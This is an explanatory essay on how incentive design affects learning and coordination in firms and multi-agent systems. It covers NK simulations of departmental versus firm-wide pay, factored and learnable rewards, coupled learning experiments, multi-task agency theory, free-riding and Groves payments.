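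Rivkin and Siggelkow illustrate the sequence with the broker Charles Schwab, which set up a separate online unit in 1995 with its own profit and loss account. The unit soon had new software, a flat price per trade and less service. Customers were annoyed to find different prices and services under one brand, and the separate computer systems made it hard for staff to see a customer's full records. Schwab merged the unit back in 1998 and kept flat commissions for everyone. This looks very much like a locally rewarded department moving fast and incoherently, but Rivkin and Siggelkow chose the case to fit their model. The unit also had a new technology and the freedom to make its own decisions, so its speed may have had little to do with how the firm measured its results.

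Departmental incentives did worse when the eight decisions formed two independent blocks of four and each department controlled half of each block. When the departments acted on their own, this firm had the lowest final performance of the designs compared. Adding a CEO who chose among the departments' proposals raised its performance above that of a firm in which each department controlled a whole block. The departments still disturbed each other enough to keep the search going, but the CEO could reject combinations that hurt the firm.

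### What department heads can withhold

A CEO can choose only among the options that department heads propose. Rivkin and Siggelkow tested this by varying how many alternatives each head could examine, in firms with a CEO and full interactions. Firms performed worse when their heads examined more alternatives. Firms whose heads examined one alternative per period tried about twice as many different sets of choices as firms whose heads examined all four.

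Suppose that two of department A's four possible changes would help the department and two would hurt it. A head who sees all four always sends up the two that help. Counting the current choices, the CEO then has three options from A and at most three from B. That makes at most nine combinations, which stay the same every period until something changes. If each head instead sees only one randomly chosen alternative, they have to send it up even if it would hurt their department, because the rules require two proposals and the only other option is to keep the current choices. The CEO then sees only four combinations at a time, but sees all 25 over many periods.

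Incentives therefore make no difference in this model when each head has only one alternative to consider, so the CEO's row in the table above has no separate entries for them. They begin to matter when heads have more than one alternative and can withhold some. Siggelkow and Rivkin's 2005 study lists other powers that can produce surprising results: heads may control the agenda, veto proposals for the whole firm or act without permission. It also found that more processing power at the bottom of a firm can slow its improvement and narrow its search.

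Paying department heads based on the firm's results would reduce the withholding. But Rivkin and Siggelkow warn that it would weaken their incentive to improve their own departments, and that they would need costly information about the rest of the firm. They give the example of the accounting firm Andersen, whose auditors were reluctant to refer clients to its consultants. Andersen looked for incentives that would reward both good auditing and referrals but never found any that worked.

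A firm with firm-wide incentives would also need a CEO. In the two-department example, suppose both heads have these incentives and the firm is at (0,1), where G is 0.35. A calculates that switching would raise G to 0.75, and B calculates that switching would raise it to 0.60. Both switch, and the firm lands at (1,0), where G is 0.50. Each head again sees a gain from switching, so they return to (0,1) and repeat the cycle forever. A CEO who compared the combinations would choose (1,1) at once. This fits the 2003 study, which qualifies the common view that firm-wide incentives make oversight from the top less valuable.

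### The match with factored and learnable rewards

A department head with firm-wide incentives has a team reward, which is factored because it is G. Departmental incentives correspond less exactly to a local reward. In the original two-unit firm, A's own earnings depended only on A's format, but in the NK model other departments can change a department's own result, so the local reward can lose learnability as well as factoredness.

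We can calculate Agogino and Tumer's two measures, factoredness and learnability, for Rivkin and Siggelkow's two departments when each department changes one decision at a time. Learnability here is the average effect of a department's own change on its reward, divided by the average effect of the other department's change on that same reward.

| Incentive | Interactions | Degree of factoredness | Learnability |
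|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental | none | 1 | infinite |
| Departmental | full | 0.75 | 1 |
| Firm-wide | none | 1 | 1 |
| Firm-wide | full | 1 | 1 |

With full interactions, any change by either department redraws every contribution, so the other department affects a head's result as much as the head does. The departmental reward is then no easier to learn from than the team reward, and it is misaligned in a quarter of cases. With ten equal departments, that share would be about 40 percent. Learnability could favour departmental incentives only where departments interact weakly.

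Even there, it plays no part in Rivkin and Siggelkow's results, because their managers do not learn from rewards. They calculate the exact value of each alternative before adopting it, assuming that the other department's choices stay the same. A head with firm-wide incentives compares G(a′, b) with G(a, b) and adopts the change if the first is higher. Such a head can detect a difference of 0.0001 as easily as a difference of 0.1. Adding 98 unrelated departments slowed unit A down in the enlarged firm, but it would not slow this head down.

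Using a difference reward instead of the team reward helped a lot in the bar problem, but it would not change this comparison or any of these managers' choices.

In Wolpert and Tumer's central equation, learnability affects how well agents do by their private rewards, and the simulated managers have no difficulty with this. Departmental incentives cause trouble because doing well by them does not always mean doing well by G. When firms with firm-wide incentives fall behind in these models, it is because heads who reject every change that lowers G get stuck at stable but inferior sets of choices, even though they can tell which changes help.

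The assumption that the other department stands still produces mistakes, as in the cycle between (0,1) and (1,0). Each head there knew exactly what a switch would do if the other stayed put, but that information was out of date by the time they acted. This problem is different from noise, and better measurement of the firm's result would not solve it.

### Adding errors of judgement

Some later models give managers less information. In *On the Role of Incentives in Evolutionary Approaches to Organizational Design* (2021), units know that their decisions may interact but must learn over time which ones do. *Cautious Exploitation* treats finding a good alternative and recognizing it as separate problems, because even a very effective way of working sometimes gives a disappointing result. In other models, colleagues' changes make a manager's feedback less clear.

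Blanco-Fernández models a firm that makes twelve decisions in three departments. Its employees also make errors when estimating their future pay, and they revise their beliefs as they are paid. Department heads always have departmental incentives. The CEO is paid on the firm's result, with more weight on later periods. To choose between two combinations of the heads' proposals, the CEO projects this pay 1, 10 or 100 periods ahead. The table gives the firm's average performance over 100 periods when the heads kept their posts throughout.

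| Interactions per decision | CEO looks 1 period ahead | 10 periods | 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, all within departments | 0.947 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 3, placed at random | 0.882 | 0.815 | 0.754 |
| 5, placed at random | 0.867 | 0.768 | 0.702 |

With the same number of interactions, performance was 6 to 8 points lower when interactions could cross departments. We would expect this if department heads pursue their own department's result, although moving the interactions also changes the landscape.

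The CEO who looked only one period ahead did best in every row. Blanco-Fernández attributes this to alignment, since the heads' bonuses also depend on the current period. But a CEO who looks further ahead has to guess what the heads will propose and learn, and Blanco-Fernández notes that the risk of error grows with the horizon. The shorter horizon may have worked best because the near-term goal was easier to judge, which would be closer to an advantage in learnability. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also does not test the main comparison, because the heads never receive firm-wide incentives.

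We can estimate how much error would change that comparison by returning to the first period of Rivkin and Siggelkow's model. Suppose heads judge their own department's result exactly, but their estimate of how a change would affect the firm contains a random error with standard deviation e. With full interactions, the true effects have a standard deviation d of about 0.14, and the average gain under firm-wide incentives becomes approximately

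0.058 ÷ √(1 + (e/d)²)

When the error e equals d, the typical effect of a change, the gain with firm-wide incentives drops to 0.041, the same as with departmental incentives. With smaller errors, firm-wide incentives keep their early lead. With no interactions, both incentives give a gain of 0.042 when there is no error, and any error puts firm-wide incentives behind.

Errors of this size are plausible if heads have to judge by results. In the firm with 98 extra units, A's comparison based on one trial of each format had a standard error of 7, which is larger than the effect of 4.

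## Why is it hard for people to learn from firm-wide results?

It is hard for people to learn from firm-wide results mainly because everyone else in the firm is changing things at the same time, so the firm's result mixes the effects of all their changes. Some of this is the same noise that slows artificial agents in large groups, and a department head can average it out. But the other heads are learning too, so last year's results may reflect choices they have since abandoned. Organization researchers call this coupled learning.

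Firm-wide results can mislead even two people with perfect measurements. Suppose both units in the original firm receive G and the firm is at (1,0), where it earns 6. By switching formats alone, A would raise G to 10 and B would raise it to 9. If both switch in the same period, the firm earns 3, and both conclude that switching was a mistake.

How often this happens depends on how often the units experiment. If each unit tries its other format at random in a fraction p of all periods, A's average result is better by 4 − 10p when it switches than when it doesn't, and B's is better by 3 − 10p. Both units therefore learn that switching helps if they experiment in one period out of ten (by 3 for A and 2 for B), but that it hurts if they experiment half the time, and collecting more data doesn't change this. Units that experiment less often can still go wrong, because if both act on what they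 have learned in the same period, they end up at (0,1) and the firm earns 3.

### Slower change and taking turns

Lounamaa and March (1987), in *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team*, studied a model with two team members and a coordinator. Each member revises beliefs about the other from experience, and the coordinator adjusts a setting that controls their coordination. Learning was a powerful way to improve the team's performance, but it was often confounded by members' errors in perceiving results, their biases in explaining them, and simultaneous learning by the members and the coordinator. When the coordinator also learns, the members have to disentangle the effects of the coordinator's changes as well as each other's.

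Lounamaa and March suggest that people in this position can often learn better by learning more slowly, making fewer changes at once, and adjusting the size of their changes. The example of the two units shows why the first two help. A bigger change is easier to see in the firm's result, but if everyone makes bigger changes, the disturbance grows too.

Taking turns removes the disturbance completely, but it takes time. In the enlarged firm with 98 extra units, a unit that changes while all the others stay the same can see the effect in a single trial. One round of turns takes about 100 trials, fewer than the 388 or so that the extra units would need if they all experimented at once. With one result per quarter, that is still 25 years. Ten departments could finish a round in two and a half years. If the departments are coupled, they might need several rounds, because one department's change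 can alter what is best for another.

### An experiment with people

Franco, Blume and Duffy (2004), in *Organizational Learning*, studied this problem in the laboratory with a simple game. Two players each choose between two actions, and only one of the four combinations succeeds. The players cannot talk or see each other's choices. If they could agree on an order in which to try the combinations, they would succeed in 2.5 attempts on average, whereas players who choose at random every time need an average of 4.

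*Decentralized Organizational Learning* (Blume, Duffy and Franco, 2009) compared people's behaviour with a model of rational players. The model predicts how behaviour should change with the size of the firm and with how much players care about later rounds, and the results supported these predictions. People therefore seem to take some account of the fact that others are also learning, but the evidence is about how their behaviour shifts between conditions, not how well they learn in a real firm.

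### Mutual confusion and joint myopia

Talking is an obvious remedy, and *Coordinated Exploration* (Knudsen and Srikanth, 2014) simulated how much of it helps. In the simulation, two specialists design a windmill. One chooses the material and the other the shape, each from 64 options, so there are 4,096 possible designs. The best design is worth 1, one other is worth 0.5, and the rest are worth nothing. Both specialists receive the same payoff, so it is a team reward, and it contains no noise.

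The specialists begin with a very coarse view of the options. In each round, each picks the category in their own field that looks best, and the team tries a design that fits both choices. A specialist who gets a different payoff than expected investigates further and splits the category, for example dividing wood into hardwood and softwood. The other specialist doesn't see the new categories. Either can ask the other about a new category, but must give up a round of their own investigation to do so. The table gives payoffs after 500 rounds, averaged over 300 runs. The generalists investigate both fields.

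| Who searches | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Two specialists who never communicate | 0.70 |
| Two specialists who ask about once in 20 rounds | 0.97 |
| Two specialists who ask about once in 10 rounds | 0.93 |
| Two specialists who ask about every other round | 0.91 |
| Two specialists who start with the same 8 × 8 categories | 0.85 |
| Two generalists who never communicate | 0.60 |
| One generalist working alone | 0.90 |

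When two specialists can't communicate, one may aim for the best design while the other aims for the second best. The result combines the material of one design with the shape of the other and is worthless. Neither specialist can tell whose choice was wrong, so one may abandon a correct belief while the other keeps a mistaken one. Knudsen and Srikanth call this mutual confusion. At the end of the simulation, specialists who couldn't communicate were still investigating in almost 90 percent of rounds.

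The pair of generalists scored 0.60 and the lone generalist 0.90, although each member of the pair ended up with nearly as detailed a view of the designs as the lone generalist. This shows that the pair's lower score was not due to ignorance of the problem.

Frequent communication causes a different problem, joint myopia. Specialists who asked every other round soon agreed on a promising region and had almost stopped exploring within 50 rounds, while those who asked once in 20 rounds were still exploring after 250. If every communicating pair ended at one of the two valuable designs, the averages imply that 94 percent of the pairs who seldom talked found the better one, compared with 82 percent of those who talked most.

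Giving both specialists the same starting categories, as a senior manager might, helped by pointing them towards the same region. Random experimentation made every arrangement worse. It did the most harm when the specialists never communicated, because each one's experiments disturbed the other's feedback. Such disturbance could help departments in the NK simulations, but managers there did not have to learn from feedback.

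Evidence from real product development is mixed. Knudsen and Srikanth point out that many large studies did not find the improvement in results that researchers expected from more communication. Their model offers an explanation, but it also predicts that more communication helps when specialists already know their own fields well, because they then have less to search for and mainly need to coordinate. In *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) found that people who can't easily judge their own contribution can still learn from neighbours whose actions affect the joint result. Teams with more interactions did modestly better when refining their work.

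### Unequal influence on beliefs

Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam (2023), in *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, extended the question to larger groups. They simulated seven reinforcement learners that each choose among seven options. One option has a value of 1 and the others have random values. An agent that chooses an option of value v receives

payoff = v × [1 − χ × (1 − F)]

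where F is the share of the other agents that made the same choice and χ sets how much agreement matters. Choosing the same option stands for choosing actions that fit together. When χ is 0, agents can ignore each other. When χ is 1, an agent that finds the best option alone earns nothing.

Each agent rates every option by the average payoff it has received from it, and usually picks the one with the highest rating. The groups differ only in how agents influence each other's ratings:

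- In a crowd, agents learn only from their own payoffs.
- In a flat team, each agent gives equal weight to its own ratings and the average of everyone else's.
- In a hierarchical team, one agent, the leader, ignores the others' ratings, while the rest behave as in a flat team.

The leader knows no more than anyone else and cannot give orders. Koçak and colleagues compared total performance after 50, 100 and 500 periods, averaging over 1,000 sets of option values for each setting. Flat teams did best when agents could ignore each other. When agreement mattered, hierarchical teams were generally ahead after 50 periods, and crowds were generally ahead in the long run.

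Flat teams coordinated badly even though their members' ratings became similar fastest. Suppose one agent rates two options 0.9 and 0.2, and another rates them 0.3 and 0.8. After averaging, both rate them 0.6 and 0.5. They now agree that the first option is better, but only by 0.1. With the randomness used in the main simulations, an agent with these ratings picks the first option 88 percent of the time, so seven such agents would all pick it only 41 percent of the time. Mismatched choices lower everyone's payoffs, so the two options' ratings stay close together and the agents keep switching between them.

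A leader whose ratings nobody else influences keeps clear preferences and changes its choice less often. The others try the leader's favourite option, find that its payoff is high because several of them have chosen it, and develop clear preferences too. This advantage fell sharply when even one subordinate could influence the leader, and a team with the same number of one-way links placed at random did not become stable. The leader also had to keep learning from its own payoffs. When agreement mattered most, teams did best if subordinates listened to the leader but not to each other.

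A team that agrees quickly can settle on the wrong option. If all seven agents choose an option of value v, an agent that moves alone to the best one gets 1 − χ, so the team is stuck whenever v is higher than 1 − χ. Crowds settle more slowly but find the best option more often. For department heads who see one result per quarter, however, 50 periods is more than 12 years and 500 is 125 years, so the hierarchical team's early lead may be the result that matters. A software team that tries something new every week might reasonably give more weight to later results.

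Each agent receives its own payoff rather than the firm's total, and the organization's performance is the average of these payoffs. When χ is 1, an agent's payoff is exactly half of what its choice adds to the team's total, because matching a colleague raises the colleague's payoff by as much as its own. The reward is therefore factored, and is in effect a difference reward. The reward is also factored when χ is 0, but at values in between, an agent may prefer to choose a valuable option alone when the team would gain more if it joined the others. So coupled learning can be difficult even after the designer has removed the noise from colleagues' unrelated results.

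### Learning from the group's choice

Managers who decide together face another obstacle, because each gets feedback on the organization's choice, which may not be the one they would have made. In *The Aggregation–Learning Trade-off*, Piezunka, Aggarwal and Posen (2022) call this learning by participating. They found that decision structures that are good at combining people's information can be bad at helping those people learn.

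For example, suppose managers choose between two suppliers by majority vote, and each independently favours the better one 70 percent of the time.

| Number of managers | Group picks the better supplier | A manager who favours the worse supplier sees it tried | One manager's vote decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 78% | 51% | 42% |
| 11 | 92% | 15% | 10% |

The larger group makes better decisions because it overrules more mistakes. But an overruled manager learns only how the chosen supplier performed, and may go on believing that the rejected one would have been better. This lack of learning may become a problem if the firm later relies on these managers to decide alone.

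### Changing behaviour instead of the reward

Slower experiments, turn-taking, communication and a steady leader can all make a reward easier to learn from without changing it, because a reward's learnability depends on how the other agents behave. In the two-unit firm, steadier behavior from B helps A much more than a better reward would. A's learnability with the team reward rises from 0.37 to 1.86 if B stops choosing formats at random and uses format 0 nine times in ten, while the best difference reward would raise it only to 0.4.

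With communication, B can keep varying its choice. If A knows which format B used in each period, it can keep a separate average for each of B's two formats, so B's choices no longer add noise to either average. A still has to predict what B will do next.

The reward is still G, so it also remains factored, but the firm either spends more time or searches fewer options. If B always used format 1, A would learn very quickly to match it, and the firm would stay at the inferior (1,1). The same loss occurs on a larger scale in joint myopia and in the hierarchical team's premature agreement.

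### Too many goals

Managers can also fail to learn what to do even when they clearly see the effects of their changes. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, simulated organizations that pursue many weakly correlated goals, such as market share, profitability, quality and customer satisfaction. They cite Marshall Meyer's observation that firms commonly have fifty to sixty top-level measures. In the simulations, managers with many goals stopped changing anything because they could not find choices that improved performance on all of them. This happened even when their decisions did not affect each other, and it got worse when the decisions were interdependent.

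If a change is equally likely to help or hurt each goal, and the goals are independent, it will help all of five goals one time in 32 and all of ten one time in 1,024. A manager who insists on improvement in every goal will therefore reject almost every proposal. This happens because the managers cannot weigh a gain on one goal against a loss on another. If they could, the goals would amount to a single G. More accurate measurements or steadier colleagues would not help, because noise does not cause the problem.

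Ethiraj and Levinthal tested three remedies: giving all managers a single goal, giving each department a different goal, and pursuing one goal at a time but changing it periodically. With all three, managers began accepting changes again, and performance improved on the full set of goals. Unlike communication or turn-taking, these remedies change what managers pursue, and the new goals are not factored. A manager told only to raise market share may accept a change that costs more in profit than the extra share is worth. But rejecting every change also costs the firm money, and in these simulations managers did less harm with an incomplete goal than with a full list of goals they could not act on.

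## Can pay in firms be both aligned and precise?

Economists who study pay reached a trade-off much like Wolpert and Tumer's from a different starting point. In their standard model, an employer cannot see what an employee does and has to base pay on a measured result. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reviews the simplest version, where output equals effort plus random noise and the employee receives a salary plus a fraction b of output. The best fraction is

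b = 1 ÷ (1 + r × σ² × c)

Here r is how strongly the employee dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c is how quickly extra effort becomes more unpleasant. If r and c are both 1, a variance of 1 gives a bonus rate of 1/2 and a variance of 4 gives 1/5. A higher rate would bring more effort, but it would also make the employee's pay vary more, and the employer would have to compensate the employee for that risk.

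When an employee's job takes only one kind of effort, the employer can't reward the wrong kind. Alignment becomes a problem once the employee has a second task.

### Congruity and precision

Feltham and Xie studied this case in *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994). A performance measure is congruent if it responds to each task in proportion to that task's value to the employer, and precise if it contains little noise. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes the same properties in terms of their opposites, distortion and risk. Budde's *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (2006) shows how the two properties combine.

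Each unit of effort on task i adds dᵢ to the employer's profit and yᵢ to the performance measure. Write d·y for the sum of dᵢ × yᵢ over all tasks. If each task costs the employee half the square of the effort, the best bonus rate is d·y ÷ (y·y + rσ²), and

surplus = ½ d·d × congruity × precision

congruity = (d·y)² ÷ (d·d × y·y)

precision = y·y ÷ (y·y + rσ²)

The surplus is what the work is worth to the employer minus the employee's costs of effort and risk. The first term, ½ d·d, is the highest possible surplus. Congruity and precision each lie between 0 and 1 and scale the surplus down.

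Suppose the head of unit A can improve A's own work, which adds 4 to A's profit per unit of effort, or help unit B, which adds 3 to B's profit. The highest possible surplus is ½ × (16 + 9) = 12.5. Let r be 1, and let every unit's profit vary independently with a variance of 4.

Suppose the head's bonus depends on A's profit alone. This measure rises by 4 for each unit of effort on the first task and does not respond to the second. Congruity is 16² ÷ (25 × 16) = 0.64, precision is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8, and the best bonus rate is also 0.8. The head puts 3.2 units of effort into A and none into helping B. This adds 12.8 to profit and costs the head 5.12 in effort and 1.28 in risk, so the surplus is 6.4. The table compares this contract with broader ones.

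| The head's bonus depends on | Congruity | Precision | Best bonus rate | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| The whole firm's profit, 2 units | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 9.5 |
| The whole firm's profit, 20 units | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| A's and B's profits, in a firm of any size | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 9.5 |

Firm-wide pay is better in firms with up to five units, and departmental pay is better in larger ones. With 20 units, firm-wide pay makes A's head divide effort between the tasks in the right proportion, but the bonus rate is so low that the head does less than a quarter of the ideal amount of each. The last row is a difference reward because it leaves out the profits of units that A's head cannot affect.

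Feltham and Xie also allow several measures with separate bonus rates. Here the best rates are 0.80 on A's profit and 0.69 on B's, which raise the surplus from 9.47 to 9.52. The best contract is slightly misaligned because it gives A a little more weight, relative to B, than the firm's profit does. The head's effort affects B's profit less than A's, and the two profits are equally noisy, so rewarding help for B involves more risk per unit of effort it brings.

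### Examples from firms

Gibbons cites several firms whose measures were easy to record but poorly aligned. Division managers at Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to produce steady growth. Sears paid its car mechanics based on the profits from repairs customers authorized, and the mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need.

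Employees' time is also limited. In lecture slides on the Nobel Prize website (2018), the economist Bengt Holmstrom points out that tasks that are easy to measure compete for attention with those that are hard to measure. One of his examples is BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which he attributes to strong incentives for output at the expense of safety. The worked contract leaves this problem out, because in it effort on one task does not make effort on the other harder. If it did, a strong bonus on A's profit would also reduce any help the head gave B.

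*Organizing for Synergies* (Dessein, Garicano and Gertner, 2010) applies the same reasoning to whole departments. In its model, a firm sells two products and can put one manager in charge of manufacturing both, who may then save money by standardizing them. Standardized products suit local markets less well and bring in less revenue. Pay based on each manager's own unit exposes the managers to the least risk, but it makes the manufacturing manager favour too much standardization and the heads of the business units too little. The firm can correct this by basing pay on more than the manager's own unit, but this adds risk and weakens incentives to work, so the best contract leaves some of the conflict in place.

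Dessein and colleagues connect this to the merger of AOL and Time Warner, which was supposed to let the company sell advertising across all its media. The divisions' advertising executives blocked the plan because they thought they could get better deals on their own than from a share of central sales.

### A comparison with factoredness and learnability

Congruity is close to factoredness. In Budde's model, a measure that responds to every task in proportion to its value ranks all combinations of effort in the same order as the firm's profit, so it is factored. The two scores differ for imperfect measures. If the head of A changes both efforts slightly in a random direction, A's profit and the firm's profit move the same way about 80 percent of the time, so Agogino and Tumer's degree of factoredness is 0.80. Congruity is 0.64 because it measures how much surplus is lost because the two profits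 diverge, which the degree of factoredness leaves out.

But each task in the model has a fixed value, so the value of one employee's choice does not depend on what the others choose. In the two-unit firm it does, so a congruity score for A's local reward would hold only for a given choice by B.

Congruity also depends on how an employee's own tasks interact. Budde gives an example in which only one of two tasks has any value, but doing either makes the other easier. The example compares a measure that responds only to the valuable task with a distorted measure that responds equally to both and has the same signal-to-noise ratio. If the employee is risk-averse enough (r above 2), the distorted measure produces the higher surplus. The original formula gives this measure a congruity of 1/2, but Budde's corrected version gives it 3/4, because the employee would do some of both tasks even with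 a perfectly aligned measure.

A measure can also follow the firm's value closely without being congruent. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price, which may rise and fall together over the business cycle. A manager paid on earnings will still neglect long-term investments, which affect the stock price but not this year's earnings.

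Precision and learnability both compare a signal with noise, but noise does harm for a different reason in each. The employee in these models already knows exactly how each task affects the measure, so noise does harm only because the employee dislikes risk. If the employee doesn't mind risk (r = 0), precision is 1 however noisy the measure is. A simple reinforcement learner doesn't mind risk and can average the noise out, whereas a manager who has understood the job for years still has a bonus that varies with other people's luck.

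Subtracting a well-chosen term helps with either problem. Firms sometimes judge employees relative to their peers, and Holmstrom (1981) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that the resulting competition is useful only as a way to extract information. For example, if all units face the same market, subtracting the other units' average profit removes the market's ups and downs from A's bonus. But as with any difference reward, A must not be able to affect the subtracted term, because an employee who can make colleagues look worse would gain by doing so.

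There is little good evidence that firms weaken incentives when results are noisy. The usual test is whether firms in more uncertain environments rely less on incentive pay, and *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds little support for this in the data. An earlier version of the paper, Prendergast (2000), offers an explanation. Firms that know what workers should be doing can assign tasks and check that workers do them, while firms that don't know leave the decision to the workers and pay for results. Output-based pay can therefore be more common where uncertainty is greater, even if noise is costly.

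### Free-riding

Holmstrom's best-known result on teams concerns a problem that arises even without noise or mistakes. Suppose ten people can each make an effort that costs them 4 and adds 10 to the team's output. If all ten work, they produce 100 at a cost of 40. But if they share the output equally, each receives only 1 of the 10 that their effort adds, which is less than the 4 it costs them, so nobody has a reason to work.

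Unequal shares don't solve this. If one person stops working, output falls from 100 to 90, but the team sees only the total and cannot tell who stopped. To deter everyone, each person's pay must fall by at least 4 when output falls to 90, so total pay for the ten people must fall by at least 40. But if the team shares out exactly what it produces, total pay falls by only 10.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved in general that when effort can vary continuously, no rule that always divides the whole output among the members makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the details of the proof. For smooth sharing rules, each member would have to receive the full value of a small increase in output, but the members' shares of that increase can add up to only one.

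The solution is to let total pay differ from output. The team's owner could pay each person 5 if output reaches 100 and nothing otherwise. Each person then gains 1 by working if the others also work, and the owner keeps 50. Holmstrom concluded that firms with an outside owner have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members. But if everyone else is idle, a person who works alone earns nothing, so all ten staying idle is also an equilibrium.

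Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that contracts of this kind do not generally achieve the ideal when team members dislike risk. Another solution is better information. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a team that measures enough separate aspects of its output can generally reach the efficient result and still share out everything it produces. When each member makes one kind of effort, the paper's condition requires only two aspects for a team of three or more, because the pattern of results then gives information about who fell short.

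Free-riding and poor learnability are easy to confuse because both get worse as a group grows. Suppose the ten people's output also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 20. If each person gets a tenth of the output, working raises their pay by 1, and the noise in their pay is 2. If a team reward pays each person the whole output, working raises their pay by 10, and the noise is 20. The signal-to-noise ratio is 1/2 in both cases, so the two rewards are equally learnable, and both are factored. But only the team reward makes working worthwhile, because the effort costs each person 4, which is more than 1 but less than 10.

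Free-riding therefore happens because the reward does not account for the agent's effort. An artificial agent that loses nothing by trying any action would treat a tenth of G much like G. For people, the size of the share matters too, so employees of a large company may ignore their stock options even if they can see exactly how their work affects the stock price.

Paying every member the whole output would cost the firm ten times what the team produces, unless it also charged each member a fixed fee. With a fee of 95, each member would receive 5 when output is 100 but owe 5 when it is 90. Each member's pay would vary with all the noise in the team's output, so removing free-riding this way increases the risk each member bears.

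Payroll records from a copper mine that paid production bonuses to teams provide some evidence on the size of the problem. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* fits an agency model to these records. It compares the mine's profits under the bonus scheme with those it could have made with full information, and attributes two thirds of the shortfall to incentives and free-riding within teams and the rest to the simple form of the bonus. The estimate depends on the model, because nobody observed how hard the miners could have worked.

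### Groves payments

Difference rewards can pay managers for the full effect of their choices without the noise of the whole firm's results. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, worked out such a payment for a firm whose units affect each other only through decisions made at headquarters, such as how to allocate a scarce resource. As in other mechanism-design problems, headquarters needs information that only the managers have, and managers paid on their own units' profits may gain by exaggerating.

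Groves compared several ways to pay managers. Headquarters could pay each manager a wage for the right decision and nothing for a wrong one. This pay would be aligned and would not depend on anyone else's mistakes, but headquarters would already have to know the right decision. Sharing the firm's profit requires much less information, but then everyone's pay falls when one manager chooses badly.

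In Groves's own scheme, a manager receives the unit's actual profit plus the profit headquarters expects the rest of the firm to earn given all the reports, minus a constant. Including the expected profit keeps the manager aligned with the firm, because the manager's pay then reflects how their report affects the other units. Since this part of the pay is based on expected rather than actual profit, the other units' later decisions and luck don't add noise to it.

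Groves and Loeb (1979), in *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, chose the term to subtract so that a division's score is its own profit, minus the reported loss to the other divisions if its report changes what headquarters decides. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the general principle as charging people what their choices cost everyone else, or paying them what everyone else gains.

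To apply this to the two-unit firm, suppose headquarters chooses both formats after each unit reports what it would earn with each. Headquarters receives the gain of 5 from matching. With truthful reports, it chooses (0,0). If it ignored A's earnings, it would also choose (0,0), which gives B and headquarters 3 + 5 = 8. A's report doesn't change the choice, so A's score is its own profit of 2.

A would earn 3 with format 1, so it might claim that this format would bring in 8. Headquarters would then expect a total of 14 from (1,1) and choose it.

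| A's report for format 1 | Formats chosen | A's profit | Received by B and headquarters | Charge to A | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | (0,0) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 (false) | (1,1) | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The lie raises A's profit by 1 but lowers A's score by 1, the same amount the firm loses. In both rows, A's score is G minus 8, where 8 is what the others would have had without A's report, so the score is a difference reward for reports.

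Groves and Loeb showed that, under their score, telling the truth is best for a division whatever the others report. Profit sharing does not guarantee this. Suppose B falsely claims that format 1 would earn it 6, so that headquarters chooses (1,1). If A receives a share of the firm's profit, it can gain by exaggerating the value of format 0 to bring headquarters back to (0,0). Under the Groves and Loeb score, A would lose by exaggerating in this way.

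Groves points out that when a firm allocates a scarce resource, headquarters can present the payment as a price for the amount each unit receives. This resembles an ordinary internal charge, but the correct pricing rule usually differs from unit to unit. If all the units are alike, they can share one rule, which gives a discount for larger quantities.

### Obstacles and replies

Every Groves payment depends on an estimate of what the others would have earned. In the example, headquarters could calculate this from the reports because it chose both formats. If A and B chose their own formats, or if A's advertising affected B's sales, headquarters would have to estimate what B would have earned without A. Groves's proof does not cover such direct effects. A constant error in the charge would be harmless, but if headquarters thought the change to (1,1) cost the others less than 1, A would profit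 from lying.

The payments also don't have to add up to the firm's profit. A's score is 2. B's report changes the formats from (1,1) to (0,0), which leaves A worse off by 1, so B's score is 3 − 1 = 2. The two scores total 4, while the firm earns 10. Groves says headquarters can treat the scores as indicators of success, which don't have to add up to any particular total. It can also scale them down to fit a salary budget without giving anyone a reason to lie, since a false report takes no effort. But smaller bonuses would weaken the incentive to work hard, which Groves acknowledges but leaves out of the model.

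Collusion is harder to deal with. Suppose A reports that format 0 would earn it 4 instead of 2. Headquarters still chooses (0,0) and A still scores 2. But headquarters would now have chosen (0,0) even without B's report, so it no longer charges B, and B's score rises from 2 to 3. The firm still makes the right decision but pays more for it. A gains nothing this time, and no court would enforce a promise by B to return the favour, but department heads deal with each other year after year, so B could return it later.

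*Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006) reports a laboratory budgeting experiment in which profit sharing turned out better for headquarters than Groves payments, reversing the theoretical ranking. Participants could communicate anonymously before they reported. With the Groves payments, they formed stable collusive strategies, which raised what headquarters had to pay. With profit sharing, communication helped them coordinate and reduced waste.

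Another objection is that managers in these models are tempted to exaggerate only because they are paid on their own divisions' profits. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* argues that managers who don't care how much of a resource they receive have no reason to lie, so headquarters can simply ask them. Groves and Loeb assume that managers do not shirk, so a flat salary would seem to be enough to get honest reports.

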